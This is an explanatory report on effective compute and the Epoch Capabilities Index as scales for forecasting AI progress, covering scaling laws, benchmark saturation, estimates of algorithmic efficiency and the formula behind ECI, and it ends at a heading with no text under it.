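# Effective Compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index as Scales for Forecasting AI

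## Why forecasters need a scale of AI capability

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often fit a curve to past data and extend it into the future. They plot an outcome that people care about, such as the length of task an AI system can finish on its own or the revenue of the companies that sell AI, usually against time. Some forecasters now replace time with a measure of how capable the systems are, and two such measures are in common use. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a system, adjusted for improvements in method. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI infers from a system's results on many tests.

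Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or operate a computer.

### Training compute and orders of magnitude

To train a language model, developers run text through a network of adjustable numbers and keep changing the numbers so that the network predicts the text better. Each addition or multiplication in this process is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOP is the model's training compute. These totals are very large. Most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took somewhat or far less than 10²⁶ FLOP per training run, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish, as reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

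Logarithms make numbers of this size easier to work with. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the exponent that 10 needs to equal that number, so the logarithm of 10²⁶ is 26. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP multiplies compute by 100 and adds 2 to its logarithm. Forecasters call each factor of ten an order of magnitude (OOM), so a doubling is about 0.3 OOMs. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so a quantity that grows by the same percentage every year appears as a straight line.

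### Scaling laws

Models get better at prediction at a regular rate as compute increases. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next fragment of a word). Researchers then test it on text it has not seen. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a loss of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, would be 4.

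A scaling law relates this loss to training compute. In its simplest form it reads

L = L₀ + a × C⁻ᵇ

where L is the loss, C is training compute, L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to data. Take an invented value of 0.05 for b. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about 11% of whatever loss remains above the floor. The next 11% costs ten times as much compute as the last, which is why people who work with scaling laws think in orders of magnitude.

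The law holds for a fixed way of training. When developers find better methods or start buying compute faster, the pace at which loss falls can change considerably from one year to the next. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed figures that OpenAI had released for its own models, tested on a fixed sample of the company's code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

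OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, regards progress on this quantity as the key to understanding advances in AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), an essay that accompanied the figures, he proposed it as a shared yardstick for developers. It would also make a convenient horizontal axis, but it covers only pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The second stage can matter a great deal. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to Epoch AI's records,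 GPT-4o got 6% right on one set of competition mathematics problems and o3 got 84%.

### Benchmarks and why they saturate

That set of problems is a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks measure what the finished model can do, whichever stage of training the ability came from. But each benchmark can only distinguish between models within a limited range of ability. Its scores form an S-shaped curve when plotted against model ability. Weak models all score near zero (or near the score for guessing), strong models all score near 100%, and better models get visibly higher scores only in the steep middle of the curve.

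The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, the competition problems just mentioned. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME. In under two and a half years, the test went from being far too hard for the best models to being nearly useless for comparing them, which fits Epoch AI's rule of thumb that benchmarks saturate within one to three years.

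*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are close to the highest score observed and too close to each other to distinguish statistically. The paper divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the uncertainty in that gap to get a ratio R. It then computes an index, exp(−R²), which is 1 when there is no gap and close to 0 when the gap is wide relative to its uncertainty. Of the 60 language benchmarks examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

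The count of 29 saturated benchmarks is less certain than it looks. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions when they calculate uncertainty, so a test with 400 questions counts as one with 20. If the best model scores 95% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 93%, the saturation index is 0.93 under this rule but 0.24 if all 400 questions count. When the researchers used full test sizes instead, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation band out of five. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but the claim that about half the benchmarks are saturated is much less so. The researchers also found no sign that keeping the questions secret delays saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

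### Three outcomes and one milestone

Forecasters seldom want to know benchmark scores for their own sake. Most of the curve-fitting has been on three outcomes closer to practical use.

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

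Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at an AI company, where 1 means no speed-up. Estimates rely heavily on surveys and judgement. In 2026, for example, one forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the arrival of advanced AI, estimated it at 2, with a lower bound of about 1.04.

Company revenue means the annualised revenue of the leading developer of AI models, so it excludes chipmakers such as Nvidia. It also depends on factors other than capability, such as how much of its computing power the developer uses to serve customers and its profit margin on them.

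Many published curves extend to a milestone that the AI Futures Project calls the Automated Coder (AC), an AI for which the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Those programmers could still be doing useful work at that point. Forecasters care about this milestone because coding is a large part of AI research, and a company with an AC could do that research faster. To date the milestone, they choose the level of an outcome, such as coding uplift or time horizon, that they think would accompany it, and find when the fitted curve reaches that level. One forecaster chose a coding uplift of 20. The AI Futures Project is unsure whether any finite time horizon corresponds to AC.

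### What to put on the horizontal axis

A forecaster can plot any of these outcomes against the date, raw training compute, the score on one benchmark, or a scale built for the purpose.

The date is the easiest variable to extrapolate against, since it requires no theory of what drives progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives a simple example in which revenue at the frontier AI companies starts at about $20 billion, grows 4.1-fold a year, and reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is a 5,000-fold increase, close to the roughly 4,750-fold that six years of such growth would produce. But the calculation leaves out chips, electricity, investment and researchers, so anyone who extends the line assumes that all the causes of past growth will keep growing as before. The group gives this kind of extrapolation some weight and prefers to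 extrapolate capabilities, partly because revenue trends change so often.

Small errors in the growth rate distort a forecast more than errors about the present level. If a forecaster overstates today's level by a factor of two, an exponential forecast is off by one doubling time, however distant the target. If the growth rate is wrong, the forecast gets worse with every year of extrapolation.

An example shows the difference between the two axes. Suppose a company's revenue is $10 billion a year, ECI is 161 and rising by 15 points a year, and revenue has grown tenfold with every 15 points. (The starting revenue is invented; the other figures come from the AI Futures Project's 2026 update.) One forecaster describes the past growth as "tenfold a year" and another as "tenfold per 15 points", and both descriptions fit the data equally well. Their forecasts differ if capability growth then halves,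 to 7.5 points a year.

| Years from now | Revenue, extrapolated against the date | ECI after growth halves | Revenue, extrapolated against capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | 161 | $10 billion |
| 1 | $100 billion | 168.5 | $32 billion |
| 2 | $1 trillion | 176 | $100 billion |
| 3 | $10 trillion | 183.5 | $316 billion |

By the third year the forecasts differ by a factor of about 32. The second forecaster did not foresee the slowdown any better than the first, but can add it to the forecast without refitting the curve. With a capability axis, a forecaster estimates separately how the outcome depends on capability and how capability will grow. Estimating that growth by extending past ECI scores against the date again assumes a steady pace. A change of pace is plausible. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning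 models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability.

The example also assumes that revenue depends only on capability. If customers need time to adopt a new technology, a slower rise in capability gives them longer to catch up at each level, so revenue at an ECI of 176 would exceed the $100 billion in the table. Forecasting an outcome with such delays requires the date as well as the capability score.

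Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) did a calculation of this kind with real data in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. Because time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of time horizon. They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028. Under those projections, the forecast date for AI to complete tasks that take a human a month, at a 50% success rate, is 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continues. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

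These delays depend on the assumption that compute, and never the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. That assumption excludes the possibility that AI systems take over the research and speed it up with the compute they already have. If that happened, a forecast that extrapolates by date would put the milestone too late rather than too early. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, lists both compute limits and automated research among the things that could change its trend.

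Raw training compute seems a better scale than the date, since it is one of the causes of progress and companies plan their purchases of it years ahead, but it doesn't account for better algorithms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year, though their data are also consistent with almost no fall, or a fiftyfold one. At the central estimate, two models trained two years apart with the same number of FLOP would differ in capability as much as if the later one had used 36 times the compute. The Claude models mentioned earlier illustrate this. According to McCandlish, people tend to overestimate the compute that went into them, and even some that advanced the state of the art used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

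A single benchmark measures capability directly, but over too short a range to support a long extrapolation. Different models also take different tests. Ho and colleagues tried to predict METR's time horizons from each of 38 benchmarks. For 20 of them, fewer than five models had both a benchmark score and a time horizon. Among the other 18, the typical benchmark accounted for 62% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon, while their combined score, the forerunner of ECI, accounted for 85%. FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, reached 97%, but with only about ten models, and a close fit is easy to get with so few points.

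Effective compute and ECI are constructed scales that cover a much wider range than any one test. Using them requires accepting that one number can represent a model's abilities, and their units mean little by themselves. An ECI of 161 makes sense only in comparison with familiar models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Effective compute also depends on a measure of capability, such as ECI, because estimating how much compute a better algorithm saves requires deciding when two models are equally capable. The AI Futures Project gave this as one reason for showing ECI by default on its forecasting website in 2026, instead of effective compute. Its model converts between the two scales by adding the same number of ECI points for every tenfold increase in effective compute.

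## Effective compute: definition and estimates

Suppose a developer finds a way to train a model as good as last year's with a third of the FLOP. The developer can save the money, or can spend the old budget in full and get a better model, one that last year's methods could have matched only with three times the compute. Forecasters call this factor of three a compute efficiency gain, and they use it to define effective compute:

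effective compute = training compute × compute efficiency gain

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives the same definition in words, as the training compute behind the leading AI multiplied by a modifier for more efficient algorithms and data. The modifier includes data because cleaner or better-chosen text also reduces the FLOP a model needs. The usual name for all these improvements, "algorithmic progress", is therefore a little narrow.

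An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* explains the idea with a graph. It plots capability against the logarithm of training compute, with a rising line for each training method. A better method moves the line to the left because it reaches every level of capability with less compute. A threefold gain in efficiency moves it by 0.48 orders of magnitude, the base-10 logarithm of 3. The vertical distance between the two lines is the extra capability a developer gets from the same compute.

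Growth in effective compute is the growth in training compute multiplied by the growth in efficiency. If a company quadruples its training compute in a year while its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two factors add, giving 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 orders of magnitude. Five such years would multiply effective compute by about 250,000, with compute contributing a factor of roughly 1,000 and better methods a factor of 240.

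Published rates are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold, for a combined 10- to 30-fold. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a report on what might happen once AI systems take over AI research, uses a rate of about tenfold a year.

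### The reference date

An efficiency gain is always relative to an older or newer method, so effective compute needs a reference date. One convention is to use a past date and define a model's effective compute as the amount needed to match that model with the methods of that time. The AI Futures Project instead uses the present in its forecasting model, where the frontier's effective compute at any time is the training compute developers would need to match that frontier with today's training process.

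The table applies both conventions to two invented frontier models, using the growth rates from the example above.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute, methods of two years ago | Effective compute, today's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from two years ago | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Today's model | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

Every number changes with the reference date, but today's model has 144 times the effective compute of the old one in both columns. Changing the date multiplies every value by the same factor, so it doesn't affect a forecast that depends only on growth. But a statement such as "this milestone needs 10²⁹ effective FLOP" is meaningless without a reference date. The factor is also constant only if the lines on the graph are parallel, meaning that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same proportion at every scale, and there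 is good evidence that some methods don't.

### How the idea developed

The first well-known measurement concerned image recognition. AlexNet, a 2012 network, included the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the pictures in a test called ImageNet. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained later networks and counted the FLOP each needed to reach that score. The lowest count fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months.

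The figure was sensitive to small choices even in this simple case. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. Counting only those 62 passes would reduce the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold.

Hernandez and Brown also gave an early definition of effective compute. They asked how much more compute researchers would have needed to match the models of 2018 by scaling up those of 2012, with more data and some tuning but no new ideas. Compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold over those six years, and the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 25-fold, so they multiplied the two and estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They called this part of the paper speculative. The 25-fold gain was measured on image recognition and may not apply to systems that play games or process language, which many of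 the largest runs produced. On machine translation, they found a 61-fold gain in three years.

A single target score is a fragile basis for a trend, so later researchers fitted statistical models to many systems at once. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for about a hundred vision models in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). In simplified form, their performance measure depends on

a × year + b × ln(compute)

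where a and b are constants fitted to the data. One more year then has the same effect as multiplying compute by exp(a/b), and better methods are worth a doubling of compute every ln 2 × b/a years. Their estimate was 8.95 months, equivalent to a 2.5-fold gain a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months.

Forecasters adopted the concept at about the same time. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the compute needed to train something like a human brain and converted expected algorithmic progress into extra training compute. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the report's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, and later models, Tom Davidson's and Epoch AI's GATE, kept the same anchor while adding the automation of AI research. The assumed rate of efficiency gains strongly affected these dates. Epoch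 AI's newsletter essay cites an argument that Cotra's date may have been more than a decade too late because the report underestimated those gains.

A forecasting model that Epoch AI published in 2023 distinguished "physical FLOP" from "effective FLOP". Physical FLOP are the operations that developers can buy, given their budgets and the price of hardware. Effective FLOP are the physical FLOP that would be needed for the same performance if algorithms had never improved. Because better data was lacking, the model started from the rate of algorithmic progress in computer vision and multiplied it by an uncertain factor to allow for faster or slower progress elsewhere.

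### Estimates for language models

Slightly better data soon followed. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) examined language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining performance fell by a factor of about three each year. This estimate excludes gains from anything developers do after pretraining.

Researchers have three main ways to make such an estimate. They can pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line to them. They can fit an equation to data from many models, as Erdil and Besiroglu did. Or they can list the known improvements and multiply their effects.

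*Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* takes the last approach, estimating how much less compute OpenAI would have needed to train a model comparable to GPT-3 about four years later. It multiplies five factors: 2.5 for refinements to the network and training method, 2.5 for a design in which only part of the network processes each word, 3 for a better balance between network size and amount of text, 2.2 for better data, and a guess of 3.5 for unpublished improvements. After allowing for uncertainty in each factor, the central estimate is a 170-fold reduction, or about 3.6-fold a year. The arithmetic is transparent, but the largest factor is the one nobody outside the company could observe, and improvements that work well separately may overlap when combined.

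Comparing individual models gives a sense of the raw evidence. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, did better on many benchmarks with about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a sixfold reduction in 21 months, or roughly 2.8-fold a year. The compute needed to match GPT-4 must have fallen somewhat faster, since DeepSeek-V3 was the better model.

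The rate also depends on the subject of the test. Comparisons at equal performance tend to give 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year for text prediction and for general-knowledge or science questions, but more than tenfold for mathematics and coding. A seven-month comparison within Alibaba's Qwen family of models gave an annual rate of 3- to 10-fold on two tests of knowledge and scientific reasoning, and more than tenfold on mathematics and coding. Developers have worked especially hard on those two subjects, so a forecaster interested in coding might reasonably use a higher rate than one interested in AI in general.

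The table sets out several published estimates, converted to annual rates where necessary.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Vision, 2012–2019, one target score | 1.7-fold | None |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Vision, about a hundred models | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 10 (95%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Language, pretraining only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
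| Whitfill and colleagues | Language, mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Epoch AI newsletter essay | Language, all training, one researcher's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The sixfold-a-year figure that Ho and colleagues derived in 2025 from scores like those behind ECI lies between the last two rows.

The ranges deserve more attention than the central figures. If efficiency alone improves, effective compute grows by 1.5 orders of magnitude in five years at a rate of twofold a year, and by 8.5 at fiftyfold. Public data can't narrow the range much, because an estimate needs each model's training compute, capability and release date, and companies often keep training compute secret. With few data points, accidents of timing can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute.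 The Epoch AI essay notes that this rate, extended to a full year, would mean a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

Statistical models avoid such results by making assumptions, which introduce other errors. A common assumption is that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this can bias the estimated rate in either direction, and the Epoch AI essay acknowledges that an earlier paper by the same author may have overstated the growth rate as much as ninefold. The essay still defends "several times per year" as a rough description because different approaches and individual cases support it. For example, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

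### Catching up and advancing the frontier

In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published much higher estimates by Aaron Scher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of score thresholds, Scher selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute over time. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines fell just under 60-fold a year (1.76 orders of magnitude). After considering other evidence, Scher made an overall guess of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

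These rates measure catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody has achieved it. Frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to capabilities that nobody has achieved yet. A follower has the advantage of knowing that the goal is possible, may know how the leader reached it, and can train on text that the leader's model generated. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes companies short of compute as the ones that rely on this kind of efficiency. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

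Frontier progress could in principle be the faster of the two. If returns to compute diminish sharply at the frontier, even a modest improvement in methods would be equivalent to a huge increase in compute. Measuring frontier progress directly would mean training a very large model with outdated methods, which no company has a reason to do.

One criticism of the 16- to 60-fold range was that it came from a few inefficient models. Many people believe that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 used enormous amounts of compute to make up for mediocre methods. If such a model is the first to reach a threshold, the next efficient model to reach it looks like a breakthrough. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold as Grok 3 about a week later with far less estimated compute, and nobody believes a week of research accounted for the difference.

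Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The average yearly fall in required compute dropped from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the critic was mostly wrong about the cause. But the critic was right that the method is unstable. The yearly fall ranged from about 9-fold to about 30,000-fold across the thresholds that counted towards the average. Later models may also have had more practice on the kinds of question in the index, which would inflate all the rates. The two disagreed little in practice. The critic expected that after one more year a model would need about 13-fold less compute to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and Scher expected 20-fold less.

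A forecast of when the leading company will reach a milestone needs the frontier rate, and using the catch-up rate instead would distort it. In the example where compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows by 1.08 orders of magnitude a year if efficiency improves 3-fold, and by 1.81 if it improves 16-fold. Calibrating the scale to past results can absorb part of this error, because faster growth in effective compute then means less capability per order of magnitude. But the forecast would still credit too much of the progress to methods and too little to compute. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at their old pace, progress would continue at 44% of its former speed with the 3-fold gain and 67% with the 16-fold gain. A forecaster using the higher rate would therefore expect a shortage of chips or money to slow progress much less.

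### Equal at what?

Every efficiency gain compares two "equally capable" models, so its size depends on how capability is measured. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* gives the example of a developer who adds artificial training text that is mostly code. The compute needed to score 50% on a coding test would fall a lot, while the compute needed to score 50% on a general-knowledge test would fall much less, and neither result is a more correct measure of the efficiency gain.

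Estimates of how much compute a new method saves depend on the target score as well as the test. The saving looks small when the target is easy, because an old method with plenty of compute can usually reach it, and very large when the target is so hard that the old method may barely reach it. In computer vision, Epoch AI found that moving between easy and hard targets could change the estimated pace of progress about tenfold.

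Averaging over many tests, or fitting a single equation to all levels of performance, removes some of this arbitrariness. But an average still depends on the choice of tests, and *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that the equation needs a lot of good data and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to hold exactly. For forecasting general capability, a broad index is the most sensible standard for equal performance, provided the forecast uses the same index throughout.

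### Gains that grow with scale

*Gradient Updates* illustrates another difficulty by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2. But the two models have fairly similar designs, so it is unclear where so large a gain could have come from.

Part of the answer may be that some inventions improve efficiency more when a developer uses more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training models with old and new methods at small scales. It mainly compared the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word after another, with the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. According to the Epoch AI essay, the Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 ×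 10¹⁶ FLOP.

Together, the tested improvements gave a gain of about 7.9-fold at the small scale and, by extrapolation, about 3,360-fold at the scale of the largest training runs of 2023. The larger figure is the product of 3.7-fold from a better balance of network size and training text, 2.6-fold from improvements that work equally well at any scale, and about 350-fold from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer. The change of architecture accounts for 72% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

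If this is right, the reference date matters after all. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* compares the extra compute that 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 algorithms with the compute that 2024 algorithms would save in matching 2020 algorithms. The two are equal if the lines are parallel. But with an invention like the Transformer, matching a large new model with old methods gives a much bigger number than matching a small old model with new methods.

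It also undermines forecasts that project compute and efficiency separately and multiply the results. Much of the measured efficiency gain would have come from using existing inventions at larger scales, so slower growth in compute would slow efficiency gains too.

The experiments provide limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. They used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the frontier estimate extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, and they did not test improvements in data or post-training. They also imply an average gain of only 2.23-fold a year at frontier scale, which is too low to explain a tenfold rate. Better data probably explains much of the rest. Capabilities kept rising during a recent period when training compute grew little, and inventions that help only at larger scale can't explain that rise.

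### Whether old gains still count

Multiplying annual gains over a decade assumes that each improvement remains useful. Critics compare this to claiming that a farm's total harvest grew a thousandfold because it grew ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next, and ten times as many pears the year after. For example, a filter that picks out the best tenth of the available text may greatly help a small model but be useless to a large one that needs all the text it can get. Training data that raises scores on one year's favourite benchmark may not improve the abilities that matter three years later.

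There is some evidence for this view. A direct comparison of the original Transformer with a modernised version, reported in *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, found that the newer one needed about six times less compute to predict text equally well. The refinements had taken about six years to accumulate, so they amount to around 1.35-fold a year, far below the usual estimates. (The comparison held the data fixed and left out some important later designs.)

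Many of the best-known improvements have lasted, which is evidence against this objection. Transformers still beat LSTMs at every larger scale that developers have tried, and the better balance between network size and amount of training text also carried over to bigger models. Savings measured between whole models released at least a year and a half apart have reached fourfold a year, which would be hard to explain if most gains were short-lived. The objection is strongest for improvements in data and over long periods, so an estimate of effective compute growth over two years is much more reliable than one over ten.

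### New paradigms

In some cases, the old methods could not have matched the new model with any amount of compute. GPT-3 handled only text, so extra compute would never have enabled it to understand images. Taken literally, the efficiency gain from GPT-3 to a model that can do so is infinite. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown suggested that scaling up an earlier game-playing system to AlphaGo's level at Go might have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more, and that comparisons going back to brute-force search would give astronomical numbers with little meaning. They recommended looking at the whole curve of performance against compute in such cases.

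An estimate of effective compute can be ambiguous even when it is finite. Suppose that, with a new kind of training, doubling compute raises capability as much as a 1,000-fold increase does now. If a company using it doubles its compute, the same improvement is an increase in effective compute of three orders of magnitude relative to the old methods and 0.3 orders of magnitude relative to the new ones.

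Using present-day methods as the reference solves this problem for past models, since today's methods can presumably match any of them with a finite amount of compute. But forecasts concern future models, and if those depend on a new paradigm, today's methods may be unable to match them with any amount of compute. A forecaster can still assign such a model a value by extending the past relationship between capability and effective compute. That value would express the model's capability in familiar units, but it would no longer be the amount of compute needed to match the model with today's methods.

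### One number for several kinds of computation

The formula treats training compute as a single quantity, which modern training has made harder to defend. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares GPT-4o with o1, a similar model to which OpenAI had added reasoning training. With little extra training compute, the score on graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, and on hard mathematics problems from 50% to 95%. A FLOP of reinforcement learning evidently raised scores far more than a FLOP of pretraining, so the sum of the two is a poor guide to performance.

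A defender of effective compute can treat reasoning training as another efficiency gain. The Epoch AI essay's table of estimates puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on tests like these. But companies publish too little about the compute they use after pretraining for outsiders to estimate a reliable trend. Reasoning models also think for longer before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use, so two models with the same score may differ greatly in cost per answer. That difference matters for revenue and for any task where AI has to be cheaper than a human, though it may not matter much for whether an AI can do a dangerous task at all.

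Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, raises the question of whether to count the teacher's training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. This is a thirtyfold gain if the teacher's compute is left out. Leaving it out is reasonable when measuring catch-up progress, because followers can use a teacher that already exists. At the frontier there is no better model to learn from, so researchers estimating the rate of frontier progress try to exclude distilled models, but developers often don't disclose which models are distilled. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Alibaba's earlier Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, and Alibaba's description of the Qwen3 family mentions distillation.

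A commercial decision to train a smaller model can also make a company's methods look less efficient than they are. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (one of the network's adjustable numbers) for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. A standard rule for getting the best model from a fixed training budget is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, so a network with N parameters needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. A company that wants a model that is cheaper to run can train a network a third of the size on nine times as much text, using 6 × N/3 × 180N = 360N² FLOP, and get about the same performance. The two models then have about the same effective compute, which is correct in one sense. But because the smaller one took three times as much training compute, the efficiency gain comes out as one third, as though the company's methods had got worse, when it had only chosen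 to spend more on training to save on every later use.

The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) calls the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught". The group gives this as a second reason for showing ECI on its website, though its model still relies on effective compute internally.

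## How the Epoch Capabilities Index is calculated

The ECI avoids the problem of counting computation because its only inputs are models' scores on benchmarks, of which there are 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. A statistical procedure uses these scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one common scale. The procedure does not use release dates, developers or training budgets, so it does not assume that ECI rises steadily with time or compute.

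### The formula

The procedure borrows from item response theory, which specialists in educational testing developed to compare students who had taken different exams. A student who gets 70% on a hard exam may be better than one who gets 85% on an easy exam, so the theory estimates the students' ability and the exams' difficulty together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the same kind of equation to AI models:

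expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has a capability, which is its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. As capability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve, staying near 0 while the benchmark is too hard and levelling off near 100% once it is saturated. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, x is 0 and the expected score is 50%.

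The slope determines how fast the expected score rises around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
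| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row gives the distance in ECI points, which is 2.77 divided by the slope because the logistic function reaches 20% at x = −1.39 and 80% at x = 1.39. ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty level well but quickly becomes useless for comparing stronger ones. WeirdML separates models less sharply but stays informative over a much wider range of ECI scores.

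Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, interpret the slope as a measure of how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, a model slightly above that level can do nearly all of them, so the curve is steep. If the tasks range from trivial to nearly impossible, each improvement in a model adds only a few more correct answers, so the curve is flatter.

Running the formula backwards gives a model's capability from its score p on a single benchmark:

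capability = difficulty + ln(p/(1 − p)) / slope

The odds are p/(1 − p), so a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, ten more ECI points multiply the odds by e, or about 2.7, whatever the model's starting score.

Item response theory normally uses right and wrong answers to individual questions, but these are unavailable for many benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues use each model's average score on the whole benchmark. This let them include more benchmarks, but it makes the index depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight in the index without adding any questions.

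### Linking benchmarks together

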